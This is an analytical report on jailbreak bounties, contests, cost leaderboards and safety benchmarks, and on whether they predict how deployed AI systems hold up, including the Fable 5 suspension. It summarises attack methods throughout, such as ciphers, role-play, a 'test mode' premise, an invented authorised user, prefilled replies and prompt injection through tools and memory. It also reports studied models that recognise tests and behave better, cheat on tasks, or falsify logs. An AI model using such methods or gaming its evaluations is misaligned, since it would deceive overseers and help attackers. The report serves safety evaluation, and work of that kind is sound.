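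More capable models were not consistently harder to break. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. Attack success rates for individual models should be read with some caution, though. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after competitors had had weeks of practice, and this may have raised the success rate of attacks against it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a later competition with a harder goal, in which participants had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers found 95 attacks that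 worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models, which fits the earlier finding that attacks on weak models transfer poorly to strong ones.

### Anthropic's private bounty

Anthropic set its testers the narrower task of finding a universal jailbreak for a model behind its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter inputs and outputs. Sharma and colleagues describe the first test, a private two-month bounty run with HackerOne, a company that organises bounty programmes. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part.

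Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten, or less for one that worked on fewer. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants knew how the system worked. After submitting a report, they learned which answers had passed and, for most of the programme, could try once more.

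They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on hours they reported themselves. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report had more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

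The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that collected points through length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers targeted the grader because it was the weakest part of the system. This is mildly reassuring about the filters, but participants spent some of the 4,720 hours beating a scoring rule that a real attacker would not face.

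One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair if the aim is to assess the classifiers alone, but an attacker would still have used the error.

Simon Willison criticised Anthropic for making a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a jailbreak that gets answers to only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need help with most steps of a weapons project. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers to ten steps in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker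 has no other source of help. Willison's objection is a good one, because someone who is missing four answers out of ten could look for them in a textbook or ask a less protected model.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it too strict to sell. The result therefore showed that a very strict filter can resist universal jailbreaks for two months, but not that a usable one can.

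### The public challenge

Anthropic then built filters that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It first tested them with about 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. No single technique got the model to answer all ten test questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the new filters also protected against universal jailbreaks.

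On 3 February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The number of people who passed the first question was also 339, so the participant count probably leaves out anyone who failed it.

For five days nobody got answers to all eight questions. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants did, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Another nearly had one, but had to put parts of the answer into the prompt for the last question. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two used several different jailbreaks. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for the names of chemicals. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000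 on the third day, and paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

The outcomes most likely differed because the filters did. Anthropic didn't state outright in its announcement which version the public attacked, but the demonstration covered chemical weapons, as the improved filters did, which suggests it was the improved version. A filter that blocks 44% of ordinary traffic also blocks many of the ambiguous prompts that attackers depend on, and the improved version had to let most of those prompts through.

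The public challenge also gave attackers better feedback, through an automatic grader they could use repeatedly to check whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that someone trying to make a weapon could check an answer only by following it, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses. The eight questions all concerned one subject, so a single method did not have to work across different subjects.

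Chance could also explain some of the difference. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the public challenge. The probability of finding none in 4,720 hours would be e^(−4720/3700), or about 28%. There were too few successes in the two tests to estimate precisely how much harder the prototype was to break.

Anthropic's automated test of its filters used thousands of prepared prompts and revealed no universal jailbreak. If the public then attacked those same filters, it took people less than a week to find a universal jailbreak that the test had missed.

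### What successor systems have shown

Cunningham and colleagues later tested four designs with similar bounties. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
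| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap first filter, stronger second filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version, with a probe of the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four attacks got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail against the separate filters. One attack did so against the filter that reads both sides of the exchange, and nobody did so against the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

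The production version has the lowest rate, but one success is little evidence. If it were only as robust as the separate filters, attackers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, so there is stronger evidence that they improve on the old design than for how they rank against each other. The tests also differed, because Anthropic changed the questions and payments during the series and the filters protected different Claude models.

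The attacks that answered all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find against the separate filters, and the one against the combined filter took 100 hours. These figures include only people who succeeded. The one high-risk attack on the production version took its finder 30 hours, but all participants together spent 1,736 hours. An attacker who knows the right approach might need 30 hours, while someone hiring attackers at random should expect to pay for many more hours.

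A bounty that turns up no successful attack shows only that the people who entered didn't find one. Anthropic learned this when outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design. Researchers have also defeated other layered filters, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that defeats them in the best-defended systems.

### How long it takes an expert

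The UK AI Security Institute has access to many developers' systems and measures how long its own experts need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies (2025) reported an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, about the same ratio.

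The UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement. That figure is accurate for two models and one kind of misuse, but protection elsewhere can be much weaker. Davies also said that getting past the safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers apparently get robustness mainly where they invest in it. Scores on ability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's view that the differences usually come from the effort and resources companies put into their defences.

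Needing seven hours to develop an attack would stop most casual users and give a provider more time to notice the attempts. But a specialist can develop the method in that one working day, and anyone who receives it can then use it in minutes.

### How much it costs

FAR.AI measured robustness in dollars on the leaderboard it launched in July 2026. Timm and colleagues first tried each of the 1,500 jailbreak combinations described earlier on eight harmful requests per subject. If a combination worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 new requests and, if it passed, on the subject's full set of 72. To count as a universal jailbreak, it had to work on at least 75% of the full set.

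| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-designed combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The average cost is the amount spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who tests each combination on a few requests, checks the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops after the first success. This would cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the subject. The widely reported figure of "under $300" is an average over many jailbreaks, and finding the first one on Gemini would probably cost a little more.

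The $14,000 is an estimate based on the rule of three, not an amount FAR.AI spent before giving up. Timm and colleagues worked out the highest rate of universal jailbreaks compatible with finding none, then calculated what a search would cost at that rate. The exact figure is $14,200, and it applies only to an attacker who draws from the same pool of combinations. Someone with a different method might pay much less. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for both of the stronger models, so it can't show which is harder to break.

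The attacker's skill made a large difference even in a static test, at least on Grok and Gemini, the two weaker models. One expert red-teamer chose combinations from the same building blocks, without seeing how any target responded. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out the cost of labour.

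No combination was universal for biological requests on any of the four models. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the automatic judge may be partly responsible. People who checked its decisions found that it had missed a third of the real successes in biology. If it missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, even one that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

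### An old jailbreak on a new model

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly. FAR.AI then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. Its premise is that the model is in an unrestricted test mode. The jailbreak worked on 100% of requests without any changes, and using it took about 15 minutes.

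Two other attacks each succeeded 99.6% of the time. One used an invented authorised user and took about 45 minutes to prepare, and the other supplied the beginning of the model's reply and took about 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were probably about as useful as its answers to ordinary questions.

The old jailbreak is about as static as a test can be, since its author wrote it for a different model. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro had resisted it, the result would have shown only that one well-known prompt no longer worked. Its success was much more informative, because a successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs. In this case, an attacker needed at most 15 minutes and no special skill.

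DeepSeek had received a similar warning more than a year before. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, which failed to block any of them. By 2026 the company's newer model reliably refused plain requests, but it still had no effective protection against a known attack. DeepSeek also can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

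### Current rates and what "within one attempt" means

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for newer models. In November 2026, the rate in its benchmark of attempts to get help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%.

The tracker describes these figures as the "chance of a break within one attempt", so they are a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The true figure could be much lower if some requests are far easier to break than others.

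Gray Swan collects attacks in its public competitions and uses them in its tests. The tests for a new model therefore probably consist largely of attacks that people developed on other models. An attacker who studied the new model itself might find more effective ones.

The competitions measure that more directly. In one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A rate of 0.3% averages one break in about 330 attempts, and a patient person could make that many attempts by hand.

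These rates aren't comparable with the benchmark's. In its competition totals, Gray Swan counts every message from a user as an attempt, so a conversation that succeeds on the tenth message counts as one break in ten attempts. Across 26 models, it counted 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything. The average therefore includes messages from the large majority who never succeeded, while a developer worried about skilled attackers should care mostly about the participants who did.

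### What contests leave out

Contests end on a fixed date, which can affect the result. In Anthropic's public challenge, hundreds of people tried for five days without anyone getting the model to answer all eight questions, but someone succeeded in the next two days. An attacker outside a contest has no deadline and can even wait for a new technique to appear.

Prizes affect what people look for. The organisers of the 2025 competition paid $171,800 for more than 62,000 violations, an average of less than $3 each, and rewarded speed and quantity as well as first breaks. Such rewards encourage people to reuse whatever works. Anthropic's private bounty paid in full for answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, and Sharma and colleagues accept that participants might have found stronger attacks if they had had a reason to continue. Someone who could use or sell a universal jailbreak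 might also prefer to keep it secret.

The choice of questions also affects the results. In the private bounty, more than 30 reports succeeded on one question and only four on another. A bounty built from the harder questions would have made the same filters look much stronger. This is partly why hours and dollars from different programmes are hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

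Contestants also have permission to attack, so they can make thousands of suspicious requests without fear of losing their accounts. An ordinary user who did this might be cut off, and in this respect a contest exaggerates the danger. But permission ends with the contest, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies. If they are right, developers don't hear about some of the weaknesses that well-meaning people find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does this kind of research and would benefit from better disclosure rules.

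Finally, the people who enter may differ from the attackers a developer fears most. Anthropic chose its private testers for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. A trained chemist working for a hostile group would not have applied, and might recognise a useful partial answer that the grader scored as a failure.

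## Whether the system tested is the system people use

Even a test with skilled, well-paid attackers can mislead if the system they attack differs from the product. The model may behave better because it detects that it is being tested, or the product may include tools and private data that the testers' copy lacked. A test can also make a system look weaker than it is, for example if testers attack the model without its usual filters.

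### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Developers can look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random test prompt a higher score than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The probes might be picking up the format of benchmark questions, so this result doesn't show that the models use the distinction.

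Some models also write in their reasoning that they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) tracked such remarks during the training of the reasoning model o3. During a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 made such a remark rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share for ability tests stayed at zero. In real ChatGPT use, reasoning about graders or oversight of any kind appeared in only about 0.03% of sampled replies. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

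A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written remarks are an incomplete measure. In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, the share of samples with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% late in that training stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

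### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's recognition that it is in a safety test distorts the result only if the model acts on it. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), four open models answered the same prompts in English and five Indian languages, with and without an explicit cue that this was a safety test. The cue increased refusals of harmful prompts in every model and language. The average increase was 3.5 times as large for harmful prompts as for harmless ones, so the cue did more than make the models generally cautious.

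Researchers can also change a model's internal representation of being tested without changing the prompt. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which doing so affected how often models complied with harmful requests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured cheating rather than refusal, using a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line to say that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

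Other studies found little effect, or the reverse of the expected one. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed the success rate substantially, with true and false descriptions having opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's objective wrongly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

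These findings may conflict less than they seem to. A model can infer which behaviour the testers want from a cue that mentions a safety test, but not from a bare statement that it is being evaluated. If this explains the difference, tests are most likely to make a model look safer than it is when their purpose is easy to guess. The purpose is especially obvious when testers openly ask for help with a weapon.

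But a real attacker's request may look just as much like a test. If a model refuses a bizarre prompt because it looks like a test, it will probably also refuse when an attacker sends the same prompt. Test results are misleading when the model responds to cues that appear only in tests, such as stock benchmark phrasing or obviously invented company names. Attackers can also exploit how a model responds to apparent tests, as the "test mode" jailbreak did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

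*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a judgement on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to remove artificial cues is to build the test from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then count each kind of misbehaviour. In the study, which covered about 1.3 million conversations, the models showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as rarely as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

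Replaying conversations also predicted what would happen after release better than a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the test did so in 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. The prediction was too low mainly because the replay did not reproduce the production environment closely enough.

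This method estimates how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, not whether a determined attacker can break it. Old conversations can't contain an attack that someone invents after studying the new model. Each replay also ends after one reply, so nobody can respond to a refusal. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional stress tests crucial for rare and severe risks.

### What a product adds to a model

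*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a tester might attack. A model is the trained network, a product is an application built on it, and a system is the product together with its users, monitoring and staff. The paper argues that most safety tests cover only the model, although attackers deal with the whole system.

Tools give an attacker more ways to attack and more to gain. An agent that reads web pages and emails is open to prompt injection, and if it can also make payments or run code, a successful attack can make it take those actions rather than just produce text. The software that connects the tools may also have security flaws. Testing the model only in chat misses these risks. In the 2025 competition run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, prompt injections succeeded nearly five times as often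 as attacks typed into the chat.

Memory carries text from one conversation into another. An attacker who gets a false instruction into an assistant's memory could therefore affect a later conversation in which the user writes nothing suspicious. A test that starts each conversation with an empty memory can't detect this.

In a long conversation, an attacker can start with innocent questions and approach the forbidden subject gradually. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages.

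Private data gives an attacker something to steal, and whether an action is harmful may depend on who receives the data. An assistant may safely save a sensitive picture to its owner's computer but could do serious harm by emailing it to someone else. A list of forbidden questions doesn't cover such cases. Wang and colleagues recommend that testers simulate the actual workplace, with some acting as ordinary employees and others as intruders who have logged in.

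A deployed system also has protections that the model alone lacks. Filters are the easiest to include in a test. The provider can also ban suspicious users and fix weaknesses, so Wang and colleagues argue that realistic attacks on closed models should assume a limited number of queries.

### Jailbreaks against a model with filters

Many published jailbreak rates come from models without filters. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding filters. They tested ten attacks, seven models and six filters, using 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same subject. The table shows the results for four of the attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. An attempt counts as undetected if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

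| Attack | Harmful answers without a filter | Undetected by OpenAI's moderation filter | Undetected by Llama Guard | Undetected by o3 used as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with a random search for a suffix | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tree search | 66% | 38% | 21% | 1% |
| Request disguised as a coding task | 54% | 47% | 21% | 1% |
| Gradual escalation over several messages | 32% | 22% | 4% | 1% |
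| *Harmless requests wrongly flagged* | – | 5% | 6% | 14% |

An attempt that the filter missed may still have failed because the model refused. The success rate against the model and filter together is therefore at most the smaller of the two percentages. With Llama Guard, tree search succeeded on at most 21% of requests, compared with 66% on the model alone. Testing only the model would have overstated that attack's success rate against the full system by a factor of at least three.

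Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak they tried can be detected by at least one of the six filters. But a company has to choose its filters before it knows which attack is coming, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. GradSafe flagged none of the coding disguises on GPT-4 Turbo. PromptGuard let almost nothing through, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its low rates don't show whether it can recognise an attack. The harmless requests were difficult ones, such as a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, and the filters would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

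The attackers in this study also had little reason to worry about filters. The suffix search, from Andriushchenko and colleagues, adapts to the model, but nobody adapted it to these filters, so it was a static test of them. Most of the other attacks had the same limitation.

Zhu and colleagues tested a filter in commercial use, Anthropic's current classifier. They ran their jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology prompts and checked the exchanges with the classifier. Apart from an injection aimed at the classifier and some complex ciphers, most existing jailbreaks almost never got through. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack optimised against the classifier itself, got through 92% to 100% of the time.

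Multiplying the separate failure rates of a model and its filter gives their combined failure rate only if the failures are independent. If each misses 10% of attacks, the two together miss 1% when their failures are independent, but 10% when they fail on the same attacks. Xin and colleagues found signs of such overlap. When a jailbreak succeeded on one of the more resistant Llama models, the prompts and answers tended to be less conspicuous and so more likely to pass the filters. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards both separately and together for this reason.

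### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak may also get past every safeguard and produce a poor answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss of quality its name and a way to measure it. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the researchers used biology and mathematics questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, either by instruction or through extra training, then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The tax is

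(accuracy without the added refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without the added refusals,

where the accuracy when jailbroken counts only questions the model answered.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers relied on the model's own safety training and reworded math problems to be about subjects such as bombs. Because odd wording might itself cause mistakes, they also wrote versions about unicorns and potions for comparison.

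The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, it lost 91% of that accuracy, which implies that it solved only about 8%. Another attack, which filled the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced accuracy only slightly. A jailbreak's success rate at getting answers was a poor predictor of their quality, so that rate alone can greatly exaggerate what an attacker gains.

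Nikolić and colleagues found no reduction in the tax for larger Llama models. Zhu and colleagues later found that stronger Claude models lose much less, which suggests that the earlier result no longer holds for leading systems. One reason is that stronger models can decode ciphers that defeat weaker ones. The two studies also used different attacks. Zhu and colleagues took most of theirs from experienced red-teamers, tried ten ways of asking for each, and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would.

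An average over 28 jailbreaks still overstates the loss in model performance for an attacker who can choose among them. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%, probably because it adds text that confuses the classifier and leaves the question unchanged. The loss may remain larger for long tasks. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, a selection of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average.

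### What a public index tells a buyer

Companies that buy AI models rarely run safety tests themselves and may rely on published scores. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one such score on 1 December 2026. It combines four public tests with a fifth that Artificial Analysis wrote to check whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals, so a model that refused everything would not come first.

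The index covers hacking, self-harm, child safety, and weapons of mass destruction and explosives. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns. It left bias and manipulation for later because the right response to them is often a matter of judgement. It also postponed leaks of personal data, malicious use of tools and more sophisticated attacks.

In the index, closed models run on their developers' own services, while open models run locally without safety classifiers. This setup sensibly imitates what an attacker could reach, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters off. But Wang and colleagues point out that someone with the weights could go further and train the model to stop refusing. A bank that runs an open model behind its own filters has a different system from the one tested, as does a company that gets a closed model through another provider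 with different filters.

A buyer can reasonably use the score to narrow a list of models. A low score is a warning, and a high one suggests that the model handles plain requests and familiar tricks well without refusing too much. But the score doesn't show how the model would fare against someone who studies it, or whether an email could make a company's assistant act against its users. Developers can also train on public tests, so Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private.

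### When a result carries over

A test result applies most directly to real attacks if the testers attack the finished product, with the same model version, instructions, filters, tools and permissions, and use the kind of account an attacker could get. Even a new version of the same model can be less robust than the last, as Franco's results for Fable 5.1 suggest.

If testers can reach only the model and the product adds only filters, failed attacks predict what will happen on the product better than successful ones do. A filter can block an answer but can't make the model more willing to give one, so an attack that fails on the model should fail at least as often on the product. A successful attack has to be tried again with the filters on, because they might block it. If the product also adds tools, memory or documents, failed attacks become less predictive too, because the attacker has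 routes that the test did not include.

The testers also need evidence that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. They can start by comparing how often it mentions being tested in each setting, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. Comparing its behaviour directly is better. After a release, Williams and colleagues run the same graders on real traffic and check their predictions against the results. The equivalent for attacks would be to check whether methods that failed in the test also fail when people try them on the live product.

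## Attacks on systems in use

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Three days later, after outside researchers had found a way past its safeguards, the US government issued an order that led the company to withdraw the model. The episode allows an unusually direct comparison between the developer's test results and what people found once they had the product.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

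Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the general public from using those abilities. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards, and it set the filters at a level that would block more harmless requests than in any earlier release. Red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak.

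Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and issued an export-control directive, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Stan writes that this seems to be the first time the US government has forced a commercial AI product offline.

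The government cited national security. A first report of a bypass doesn't show how far the method extends, and if this method had worked on Fable 5's strongest abilities, foreign hackers could have used a public product to do what Anthropic had reserved for its partners. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Anthropic called the order disproportionate and warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt the release of every frontier model. That warning seems right if the standard requires that nobody can find any bypass, since no developer has met it. The government's best argument was for a short pause while experts assessed how serious this bypass was.

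### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities and had only allowed routine defensive work.

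The comparison is good evidence that these answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the method itself. Fable 5 is dangerous mainly because it might find flaws that other models miss, and Anthropic's post doesn't describe any attempt to use the method on such flaws.

Anthropic's own rules also make the exploit code harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities. In July, Anthropic published the four categories its cybersecurity filters are meant to distinguish:

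- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) and writing exploits, are normal work for security professionals but could do great harm. Fable 5's filters should block these too.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The filters block many of these requests as a safety margin.
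- Benign uses include fixing known flaws and analysing logs.

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained appears to fall in the low-risk category, where a missed request matters little. Code that exploits a flaw looks more like the high-risk category. Anthropic argues that weaker models could write the same code. That affects how useful the code was to an attacker, but the filter still probably didn't work as intended in this one case.

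### How access returned

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the directive. The Commerce Department stopped requiring a licence once Anthropic had made several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

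Anthropic's published commitments mostly concern access and information. It will give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before a broad release. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing. Anthropic promised staff and computing power for joint research and said it would help develop a voluntary industry standard.

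The main technical change was a new classifier trained to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. This is a static test of an attack the classifier was trained to stop, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a variation designed to get past it.

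The repair also made Fable 5 less useful, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so an attacker loses little if it answers the request. Falling back to Opus 4.8 makes sense if the aim is to withhold only what Fable 5 can do and other models can't, but blocking this behaviour probably improved security very little.

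Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, although the earlier one had let the Amazon technique through.

### Whether the bypass contradicted the tests

Anthropic's central claim was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That was still true after the Amazon researchers' report, because their method gave access to only a narrow set of behaviours. At launch, Anthropic had also said that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that it expected people to find some.

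Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets answers only within the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic rates every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

A model can therefore do well on a test for universal jailbreaks and still have many smaller weaknesses. Franco's automated tree search also pointed to this, getting harmful answers from Fable 5 on about 5% of goals. The Amazon finding does contradict the broader belief that the safeguards would stop anyone from getting help with blocked security work. A customer or an official might easily have formed that belief from the test results.

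*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 later resisted FAR.AI's jailbreaks. FAR.AI ran those tests in July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so they don't show how strong the safeguards were at launch. The tests also left out methods that adjust to the target's responses.

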